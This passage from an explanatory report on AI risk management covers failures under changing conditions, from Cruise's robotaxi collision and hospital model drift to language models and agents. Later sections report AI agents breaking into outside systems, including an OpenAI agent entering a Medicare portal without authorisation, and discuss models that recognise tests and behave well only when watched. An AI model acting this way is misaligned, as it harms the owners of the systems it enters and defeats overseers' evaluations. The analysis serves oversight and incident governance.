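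If a company requires data to justify a shutdown, it will keep operating after an unforeseen failure even though nobody knows how likely that failure is. A safer rule is to stop after any severe injury that suggests an unknown fault and restart once there is a tested remedy. The company should adopt this rule before launch. It may not have to stop everything. Cruise could have put safety drivers back in the cars, or perhaps disabled the pull-over manoeuvre after collisions. The software update in its recall had a similar effect to disabling the manoeuvre, since it would have kept the car still on 2 October.

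California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the company has since ceased operations.

### Learning from incidents

When one company has a failure that nobody foresaw, other companies can anticipate the same failure, but only if they learn what happened. Cruise's reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the collision left out the dragging. A competitor reading them would have learned about a collision but not about the flaw in the software's response to it.

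Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that organisations record AI incidents inconsistently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the EU AI Act's reporting duty mainly covers harm that has occurred. If a taxi pulled over after a collision and just missed someone on the ground, the event could go into the database, but the developer would not have to report it as a serious incident under the Act. Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. There are also no standard requirements for what developers should monitor and report. A report that meets the EU deadlines described earlier is still of little use if it omits the cause.

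Automated monitoring does not catch all of these failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Engineers set monitors to look for problems they expect, so reports from users and bystanders are especially valuable for finding unexpected ones. The first public report of the Cruise dragging appears to have been a *Forbes* article that quoted a local politician.

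Near misses provide far more data than accidents, but reports of them are most useful for failures that often almost happen. NHTSA's investigation of Cruise covered 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions. Investigators could learn a lot from the other 1,108 about how the cars behaved near people, but nothing about what they did after hitting someone.

Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a report template, but they leave open how much reporting should be compulsory. Requiring reports of every near miss would give authorities more warning, but they might not have time to read them all.

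### Permission that expires

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes requiring high-risk systems to have a digital certificate for each use and jurisdiction. Assessors would score a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk uses, every score would have to reach a threshold. With a threshold of 80, a system with scores of 90, 88, 85, 60 and 92 would fail because of the 60, even though its average is 83. Where safety is critical, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to reach the threshold.

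Each certificate would have an expiry date. An authority could revoke it earlier if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved wrong, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators raised the thresholds. Expiry helps against unforeseen failures because it forces a review even if nobody has noticed a problem. EU certificates from notified bodies also expire, but most Annex III systems don't need one.

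The scores are less convincing. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet a system must score above the threshold to pass, so safer systems would pass only if the scale were reversed. The score would also omit any unlisted event, as a risk register does. Saparning reports no trial of the scheme. Its argument that AI has no equivalent of an airworthiness certificate overlooks the FDA's authorisation of medical devices and California's permits for driverless cars.

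California's permit gave the state a quick way to stop Cruise, but using it depended on accurate information. The DMV said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging and that it had found out from another agency. An authority that can revoke a certificate in seconds would also need accurate information to know when to revoke it.

### When should a system stay out of use?

One precautionary approach is to consider how large an irreversible harm could become before anyone could intervene. This is more workable than forbidding any system whose failure would be irreversible, on the grounds that nobody can learn from such a failure and put it right. Applied strictly, that rule would also forbid cars and most medicines, since every death is irreversible.

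Suppose an alert system saves 20 lives a year at a hospital, and the worst unforeseen failure could kill 100 people before staff switched it off. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, the system is worth using as long as the chance of that failure is below 20% a year. About 14 hospitals could show this with 95% confidence by running the system for a year without such a failure, if their risks are independent and conditions stay the same. Now suppose a system that manages a country's water treatment also saves 20 lives a year, but could kill 100,000 people. The chance of that failure would have to be below 0.02% a year, and showing this would take about 15,000 years of operation without one.

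The precautionary argument is strong for the water system, because no feasible test could provide the necessary evidence, but weak for the hospital system, because withholding the alerts would result in 20 more deaths a year. To tell the two cases apart, assessors need to know what each system controls, how many people depend on it and how quickly someone could take over, but they do not need to foresee the cause of a failure.

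Anyone can imagine a catastrophe for any system, so those who want to withhold a system should have to explain how its failure could do so much harm, even if they cannot say what would trigger it. Whatever is used instead can also fail in unforeseen ways. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as evidence that groups of people also struggle with rare, extreme events. They add that a severe accident can create enough unease to keep people from benefiting from a technology, so some caution may help prevent useful systems from being abandoned.

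A developer can often make the choice less stark by changing the system. If the water system could only recommend chemical doses, and a separate valve physically limited each dose to a safe range, an unforeseen error in the model could do much less damage. Engineers would have to be sure of the valve instead of the model, and the country would keep most of the benefit.

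## Which kinds of expertise are needed, and how do they work together?

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital's governing committee for clinical AI made the decision, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter whose authors include the committee's chair. They explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, a kind of change called concept shift. Many patients now had a fever because of COVID-19, so fever was weaker evidence of sepsis.

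Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the model raised 953 alerts a day for 10,159 patients, or about 9%. Three weeks after the first case, it raised 1,363 a day for 6,634 patients, or 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, which could explain the higher percentage. But having fewer healthy patients cannot increase the total number of alerts, so the additional 410 a day probably came from new patients with COVID-19.

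The count supports the nurses' complaint, but it does not show that the model had become less accurate, because Wong, Cao and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when a hospital is short of staff, so the committee had a reason to act before anyone had measured the error rate.

Michigan could act because the nurses' reports reached a committee that understood the model and had the authority to switch it off. Finlayson and colleagues recommend giving staff an easy way to report concerns and replying to each report, so that staff know somebody has read it. They also recommend a committee that combines expertise in the AI system with expertise in how the hospital uses it.

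### Who can judge what

Finlayson and colleagues list common causes of shift in hospitals, with tasks for the committee and frontline staff. One cause is a new blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* explains that a positive result on older tests almost always meant a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive tests can be positive in various conditions.

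Suppose an emergency department uses a model that raises an alert whenever troponin is detectable. Each month the department sees 1,000 patients with chest pain, 100 of whom have had a heart attack. The laboratory then switches to a more sensitive troponin test.

| Per month | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Heart attacks missed | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | 45 | 270 |
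| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 26% |

A cardiologist could have predicted the false alarms, but only if the laboratory manager had told her about the switch. Some of the relevant knowledge lies outside medicine. The supplement cites research showing that recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after the US introduced new billing codes for sepsis. Hospital billing staff were probably best placed to expect that rise.

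A statistician can work out how much data each check needs. Checking 30 alerts, less than three days' worth, would be enough to show that most are now false. Confirming that the share of heart attacks missed has halved would take about 180 heart attacks, or nearly two months of data, for a test with a 5% chance of finding a change when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting the halving if it is real.

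Engineers can find out how the software handles values it was not built for. If the new test reports troponin in nanograms per litre instead of per millilitre, every number becomes 1,000 times larger. The supplement describes how a model that predicts deaths in intensive care suddenly performed worse when a hospital changed its data management software. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently.

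Human-factors specialists study how people use equipment, so they can find problems that testing the model alone would miss. If staff acted on every alert before the switch but now ignore one in five, they respond to 76 heart attacks a month instead of 90, even though the model flags more of them.

A lawyer can explain what obligations the hospital has, and to whom. For example, the new test may take the model outside the conditions a regulator reviewed, or the contract may require the hospital to tell the developer about the test.

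Patients can say how bad a false alarm is. The new test finds five more heart attacks a month but also causes 225 more false alarms, or 45 for each extra heart attack found. A cardiologist may think of a false alarm as a night under observation, while a patient paid by the hour may think of the bill and the lost wages.

*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) points out that drift alarms often go to on-call engineers, although interpreting them takes a deep understanding of the model and its setting. An engineer who lacks that understanding might see troponin values jump overnight and reasonably suspect a broken data feed. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published research, adds that separate tools often monitor separate parts of a system, which makes it harder to tell a broken feed from a real change in the patients.

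### What the developer knows and what the hospital sees

The developer of the heart attack model knows that its training data came from the old test, and the hospital knows that the laboratory is about to switch tests. Neither can predict the false alarms without the other's information.

Model documentation can give the hospital some of that information. A good information sheet would list the laboratory tests, equipment and patients behind the training data, so the hospital could compare them with its own plans. But a developer can only document what it knows. The supplement describes a model for detecting hip fractures that received only X-ray images. Researchers found that it had learned to depend on the scanner's brand and model and on the date of the X-ray order. Its performance dropped significantly when they compared patients matched on these factors. A sheet that accurately listed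 its inputs as "X-ray images" would not have warned a hospital about the effect of a new scanner.

Contracts can require each side to tell the other about changes. Newswire's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, a market researcher's press release, reports that a growing number of vendors agree to announce changes, let a hospital stay on a fixed version, and retest after a major update. These terms cover changes to the model, but the troponin problem starts in the hospital, so the contract would also have to cover new laboratory tests. Similarly, the contract for the feeding-tube software could cover new X-ray machines.

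Even with a contract, information can fail to pass between a hospital and its AI vendor. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. One reported that the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback. Others found that their hospital's privacy rules slowed or blocked sharing data the vendor needed. Participants also lacked an agreed definition of an "AI adverse event", so it was unclear what they should report.

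With a shared registry, hospitals don't need a separate arrangement with each developer. The American College of Radiology (2024) launched one, called Assess-AI, in November of that year. Hospitals submit the AI's results and the radiologists' reports, with patients' identities removed. Language models extract the radiologist's finding from each report, and the registry calculates how often the AI agrees with it. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), hospitals can compare their figures with national ones for the same task, such as detecting misplaced tubes or bleeding in the brain, and then investigate the disagreements locally.

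The comparison helps locate a shift. If agreement falls at only one hospital, the cause is probably local, and if it falls at every hospital using the same product, the developer should investigate. The college also expects the data to help developers improve later versions.

However, the registry measures agreement, which is only a proxy for accuracy. A radiologist who sees the AI's result before writing the report may repeat its mistake, and the registry would count the case as a success. The registry also needs more members. *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, in Radiology Business, reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were joining.

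A joint review board would let people from both sides examine the same evidence. Finlayson and colleagues advise committees to work with developers on a checklist and on regular monitoring. The developer has an interest in keeping its product in use, so it makes sense for its engineers to answer the board's questions but not to vote. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* similarly limits the vendor's role. Vendors may supply documentation and updates, but the hospital remains responsible for authorising the model and should keep its own record of the version in use.

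### Who owns the monitoring?

Bringing the right experts together does not ensure that anyone maintains the models. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, specialists in medical data systems, and legal and policy experts. Nearly all of them knew that models can degrade, but the researchers found no example of a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them. One participant recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice.

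Participants often said that monitoring was someone else's job. One computer scientist thought it was not a researcher's job, but that hospital IT departments were too overwhelmed to do it. A legal expert said that relying on doctors to catch the errors was like taking every player except the goalkeeper off a soccer field. Staff turnover made the problem worse because junior engineers learned how a system worked and then left for better-paid jobs. Owens and colleagues also suspect that institutions can benefit from not knowing about harm, because they may then escape liability for it.

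The study was small and recruited partly through personal contacts, so it is better evidence of how monitoring gets neglected than of how often this happens. But in a much larger survey reported by ONC, the US government's health IT office, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 held several bodies accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds had a special committee or task force, while IT staff were accountable in only 41%. The two findings are compatible, because a hospital can name four accountable bodies and still have nobody who checks the error rate each week.

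The most common complaint among the 16 radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed was a lack of time and resources for monitoring AI, and one had done the work unpaid. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mainly because their projects were still at an early stage. Some said colleagues rarely recorded the AI's errors consistently, because pressing a button for every case adds to the workload the software was meant to reduce. A survey of 91 practitioners from various industries found similar complaints about workload and too many alerts (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*).

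*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), another literature review, recommends that organisations decide who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts and who can approve a response. For the heart attack model, these might be a data analyst, a cardiologist and the head of the emergency department. The review also suggests testing monitors against past incidents before relying on them, which would show whether an alert reaches all three.

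### Who gets heard, and in which vocabulary

The people who first see a model's errors often have the least say in decisions about it. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 36 US medical research institutions about their decisions on generative AI. Senior leaders took part at 94% of the institutions, while nurses, patients and community representatives took part far less often. An ethicist was involved at 36%. None of the eight institutions without a confirmed formal committee involved patients or community representatives.

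Committee members may also need enough standing to bring about changes, as bank supervisors expect of a reviewer. Some staff at Stanford's hospital evidently lacked it. The hospital interviewed staff about how they worked while it was preparing an alert for patients whose condition was getting worse. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical Deterioration Prevention with AI* (2023) reports that when people disagreed, staff who were not doctors often did not feel able to act, and that some patients may have missed timely treatment as a result. Michigan's nurses noticed the excess alerts early, but that might not have helped if nobody had listened to them.

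Even people with equal standing can misunderstand one another when they use the same word differently. In machine learning, a "validation" set is often data that developers use to choose a model's settings. To a doctor, validation usually means a test on new patients, and to a bank it means a critical review. A developer could truthfully tell a committee that a model had been validated when no outsider had tested it. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (2026) notes that "tool" can mean a method or a framework to a social scientist, and advises teams to agree on the meaning of such terms at the start.

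Evidence that a shared vocabulary helps is limited. In an interview study, *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), AI researchers described communication with partner organisations breaking down over jargon. They said that long relationships helped, as did a partner who already knew something about AI. *Developing Shared Vocabulary System For Collaborative Software Engineering* (2025) found that a shared vocabulary took effort at first but later made messages clearer and more efficient. However, its experiments paired people with AI coding assistants, so it is uncertain whether a committee of doctors and lawyers would benefit in the same way.

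### Organisations without specialists

A small hospital may have no statistician, human-factors specialist or machine learning engineer. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), which Microsoft sponsored, says rural hospitals often have too few patients and technical staff to adapt or maintain outside models. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, found that a shortage of data science expertise was among the obstacles researchers mentioned most, after poor and scarce data.

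Small hospitals also have little money for this work. The Advisory Board (2025) reports a survey in which they devoted a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets to AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% at large health systems. For a small hospital with $500,000 in that budget, the median share would be $11,500, far too little to hire a specialist.

North Country Hospital in rural Vermont set up an AI committee although it has no data science department. In *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, Batchelder and Dale describe how the members' questions differ by profession. A clinician may ask whether a tool affects medical judgement, an ethicist whether it widens disparities, and an IT specialist where the data go. Members new to AI ask what could go wrong. The hospital sends vendors a questionnaire that covers drift, and each tool has a "business owner" who reports its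 results to the committee.

This arrangement costs little, but the committee depends heavily on the vendor's answers. If a vendor says it retrains the model every year to prevent drift, there may be nobody on the staff who can tell whether that is often enough. The article also describes the committee favourably, but Dale co-chairs the committee and Batchelder's consulting firm sponsored the piece, which contains no error rates. A small hospital could get more independent help by sharing a statistician with its neighbours or joining a registry. Some of the radiologists in the study by Chow and colleagues wanted Britain's regional imaging networks to do this work for small hospitals.

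### Does wide participation slow decisions and blur responsibility?

Michigan Medicine's current *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* supports this objection. It gives votes to nine departments or units, including nursing informatics and ethics. Six must be present, and approval must be unanimous. The committee normally meets once a month, and a new model may first have to run in the background for six months. If a hospital used the same monthly schedule for the heart attack model, it would wait two weeks on average for the next meeting, and the model would raise about 135 false alarms in that time.

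Participation can also let everyone avoid responsibility. One computer scientist told Owens and colleagues that with the right mix of people on a team, "you can all share the blame together" if the decision is wrong. The speaker meant this as practical advice, but sharing the blame serves patients poorly if it means that nobody has to fix the problem.

However, Michigan learned of its excess alerts from nurses, and some patients at Stanford may have missed timely treatment because staff felt unable to act. A narrower group would decide faster but might not learn of problems that need a decision. No study cited here compares patients' outcomes under broad and narrow committees. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which surveys earlier reviews, finds little mature evidence of any kind from systems in routine use.

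The objection is strongest when a hospital uses the same procedure to approve a model and to stop one. Six months of review before a launch may protect patients, but a month's delay in stopping a faulty model exposes them to harm. Michigan's charter allows additional meetings, and in 2020 the hospital paused its alerts within about a month of its first COVID-19 patient. North Country has a faster review for administrative tools that do not affect patient care, but a fast way to stop clinical tools would be just as useful.

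One person can remain responsible even when many people advise. A participant in the study by Owens and colleagues suggested copying the rules for US hospital laboratories, which must each appoint a director. The director can delegate tasks but remains the single point of contact. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* similarly calls for a named clinical owner and a committee with several kinds of expertise.

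In the emergency department, the senior doctor on duty could be authorized to pause the heart attack alerts. A day's pause would leave about three heart attacks unflagged, although doctors would probably find most of them anyway, so pausing should be a doctor's decision and not an automatic response to a drift alarm. The committee could then meet within a week, with the cardiologist, the statistician and a patient representative present, to decide whether 45 false alarms for each additional heart attack detected are acceptable or whether the developer must first raise the model's troponin threshold.

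## Can the frameworks cover general-purpose models and AI agents?

The heart attack model in the previous section does one job, so a cardiologist and a laboratory manager can list most of the changes that would make it less reliable. A **general-purpose model**, such as the language model behind a chatbot, may draft a letter for one user and explain a blood test to the next, and its developer cannot know what users will ask for. An **AI agent** is a general-purpose model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

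Most frameworks start from a system's purpose and operating environment, which are hard to state briefly for a general-purpose model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems. A general-purpose model's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the software around it, so an assessor who considers only the intended use will miss many of them. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

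Suppose a city housing office builds an assistant for tenants on a vendor's general-purpose model. Tenants can type whatever they like.

### Can a benchmark average describe future use?

The office writes a benchmark, a fixed set of 1,000 test questions. The assistant gets 2% of the 900 routine questions wrong and 20% of the 100 questions about eviction notices, for an average error of 3.8%. That average would fall to 2.2% if 1% of real questions were about eviction notices, and rise to 11% if half were. The robot company could use its snow forecast to reweight its results, but the office has no forecast of what tenants will ask.

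Mukundan and colleagues argue that the difficulty goes beyond not knowing the mix of questions. A benchmark average is informative about future use only if the test represents the process that will produce future inputs. In open-ended conversation, that process includes the user's choices, the model's own replies, the interface and the workflow, and developers cannot identify it from a record of past conversations alone. They conclude that unless the developer can justify its assumptions about that process, benchmark averages "lack a defensible interpretation" as guarantees for the intended use.

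A fixed list of questions cannot represent the conversations that two different models would have with the same user, because each model's replies affect what the user says next. For example, a tenant might mention a letter from her landlord. If the assistant asks for the date on the letter, her next message will contain it, and the advice will probably be right. If the assistant offers general advice instead, she may leave without mentioning that her court hearing is tomorrow.

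The argument is weaker for an office that already has records. Suppose evictions have made up 8% to 12% of questions in each of the past 24 months. The average error should then stay between 3.4% and 4.2% if the error rate for each kind of question doesn't change. A new eviction law could make that assumption false, but banks and hospitals make similar assumptions about their own models. Benchmarks can also support some comparisons without a forecast. A model that makes fewer errors than another on both routine and eviction questions has a lower average error on any mix of the two.

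The vendor is in a harder position because it sells the same model to housing offices, hospitals and game studios, and the mix changes whenever a large customer launches a product. An average across all these customers would not describe any of them. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit boundaries that cover tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. The housing office could list such boundaries, but the vendor would have to give up most of its market to do so.

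### What happens between the test and the field

Recent studies suggest that language models' good test results often don't hold when people use the models. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The models did well on the scenarios when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group that used its usual resources. The two groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they chose what to do next. Some users left out information, the models misread some messages, and users did not always follow good recommendations.

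In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some with access to GPT-4. The students with access did better than the control group during practice but worse once they had to work alone, so a developer who measured only practice scores would have reported a success. A version with tutoring safeguards largely removed the harm.

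Such studies soon become outdated, and newer models probably make fewer factual errors than GPT-4. But better knowledge alone does not solve the problem Bean and colleagues found, because a model must still ask about symptoms that users don't mention. The participants also worked through invented cases, so the experiment shows that a gap exists but does not measure its size among real patients.

A widely quoted measure for agents is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. In January 2026, one of the measure's main authors warned that many people overstate its precision, and added that it is not the length of time an AI can work independently (METR, 2026). A model with an eight-hour horizon could therefore still fail at a short job that depends on knowing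 how a particular office works.

A test can also be too easy to show the full extent of a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. A test with no failures would be good news for the housing office, but it would be too easy to help an assessor find out whether a model could break into a computer network.

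### When the vendor changes the model

Vendors regularly update general-purpose models, and a deployer connected to "the latest version" gets each update automatically. Suppose an update cuts the housing assistant's error rate on routine questions from 2% to 1% but raises it on eviction questions from 20% to 26%. The average error on the benchmark falls from 3.8% to 3.5%, so the vendor can truthfully announce a better model even though more tenants get wrong advice about eviction.

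The office's evidence is out of date because it describes a model that is no longer running. This is not distribution shift for the vendor's model, since neither the tenants nor housing law has changed. But distribution shift does affect any software the office built around the model, because that software now receives different answers. For example, a filter that looks for the phrase "seek legal advice" stops working if the new version words its warnings differently. Waymo's update caused the same kind of problem inside its own cars, but Waymo, unlike the office, controlled both parts.

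Vendors can miss such changes too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's model within days because the model had become excessively flattering, although most of the company's tests before release had looked good.

The office can ask the vendor for a fixed version and rerun its own questions before moving to a new one. Its 100 eviction questions are too few, because detecting a rise from 20% to 26% takes about 290 by the calculation used earlier for X-rays. Vendors eventually retire old models, so the contract should give the office enough notice to run the test and, if necessary, find another supplier.

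### Agents that change their own inputs

An agent's actions determine the situations it faces next. Suppose the housing office wants an agent to handle repair requests that each take 50 steps. The office tests the agent on records of staff doing the work, starting each step from the correct situation, and finds an error rate of 1% per step. At that rate, the office would expect an average of half an error per request.

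In use, each step starts from the result of the agent's own previous steps. If the agent opens the wrong tenant's file, it enters a situation that the staff records do not contain. Suppose its error rate then rises to 20% a step and it never recovers. The chance that it is still on track at step t is 0.99^(t−1), so

expected errors = Σ [0.99^(t−1) × 1% + (1 − 0.99^(t−1)) × 20%] ≈ 2.5 over 50 steps,

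which is five times the figure from the test. Over 100 steps the total is about 8, against a predicted 1. This is performative prediction on a small scale, with the agent moving its own distribution within a single task.

Running the whole task in a realistic copy of the office's systems would reveal the problem, provided the copy is set up as the testers believe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet.

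Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and staff found the fourth incident only while assembling material for METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but a company that stopped after the first search would have unknowingly reported too few incidents.

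### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then ran its own instructions on the server of a Medicare statistics portal, without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

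| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, see the email | 84 |
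| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials know | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure.

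An assessment based on intended use would probably have missed this risk, because the harm came from the means the agent used. Its task, research into medical spending, sounds harmless, and a wrong total in a report would have hurt nobody. Many other checks would also have missed the agent, because it was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Tests of those models did not cover it, and post-release monitoring could not start because OpenAI had not released it.

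A list of approved websites, the equivalent of the taxi's map, might not have helped either, because a sensible person would have included a public portal of Medicare statistics for this task. OpenAI would have had to limit what the agent could do there, for instance by allowing it to run only the portal's standard reports. The agent also created a small test file on the server. An automatic check for actions like that could have stopped the agent at the time, but OpenAI found the breach weeks later.

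Most of the delay came before anyone in Australia could act. OpenAI recorded the breach at least 29 days before it sent its email, which went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Telephoning the agency in August would not have required a new theory of AI risk.

### How regulators and developers have responded

American bank supervisors left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, but the EU included separate rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", and assesses risk based on what a model can do and tends to do, rather than on a purpose. Developers who sign up define acceptable levels of risk in advance, test the model, monitor after release whether the risk is still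 acceptable, and report serious incidents. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it.

| Response | What it assesses | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Nothing specific to these systems | The bank, under its general risk management |
| EU Code of Practice | The model, for severe and widespread harm | The developer, with oversight from the European Commission |
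| Developers' risk reports | The company's own models, including some it has not released | The developer, sometimes with an outside review |

None of these would help the housing office much, because wrong eviction advice in one city falls well below the level of systemic risk. The office would have to rely on its own tests, its contract and, where they apply, the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the unresolved problems by whether scientists disagree, new practices conflict with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what everyone agrees they should. Under this scheme, the missing deployment distribution is a scientific problem. OpenAI's late email is a failure of implementation, which more research would not have fixed. They offer no solutions. They also leave monitoring and review out of their survey to keep it manageable, so it gives little help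 with the stage at which the Medicare breach went unnoticed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, has eight claims, each with evidence. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists weaknesses in its argument, including that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

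A model that can distinguish tests from real use creates a form of distribution shift that reweighting cannot correct. If the model behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test, and all the tests are recognisable as tests, the test data contain no examples of how it behaves in other situations. More tests of the same kind would reduce the estimate's margin of error without correcting its bias.

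Anthropic's overall rating for misalignment has risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. Its previous rating for chemical and biological risks was therefore based on an overestimate of that protection.

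In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

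The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR expected future reviews to have different terms.

A safety argument based on a model's limited abilities weakens with each new model, and evaluators are running out of tests that could show where the limits lie, as METR found with Mythos 5. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. Readers cannot fully check that judgement. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR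 had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

It is also unclear what would follow from a bad rating. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, that Anthropic has dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that risks are under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The change also leaves Anthropic free to carry on, just as a grid operator is if it sets no error limit.

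### Should assessors examine the use or the model?

Some people hold that assessing each use is enough, and that a general safety score for a model is uninformative, because harm depends on the people and setting involved. For example, only the housing office knows which deadlines apply to its tenants. Mukundan and colleagues make the related point that a good result in a medical trial supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow tested, not the model used alone.

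One reason to assess the model itself is that a single customer's tests can easily miss a rare flaw. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in 100,000, and 10,000 customers each test 500 conversations. Each customer has a 0.5% chance of seeing the flaw, but together they would see it about 50 times. Another reason is that some uses have no deployer who would carry out an assessment. Criminals will not assess their own use of a model, and OpenAI's agent was working inside the company that built it.

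The dispute affects how people explain failures. According to the criticisms that Mowshowitz lists, Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from that statement. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. A model that will attack real systems whenever someone mislabels them as simulated is a risk in any workflow with a network connection.

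Assessing a model for one specific use can suffice when the deployer controls the model version, the kinds of input and what the output can do. The housing office could come close to this level of control by fixing the version, sending every eviction question to staff and preventing the assistant from changing records. If it adds an agent that can browse the web or edit tenants' files, it also needs to know how the model behaves when something prevents it from completing a task. The office lacks the staff and access to find this out. The vendor has both, but it would have to read customers' conversations to learn from failures across them, and a housing office has good reasons to refuse that.
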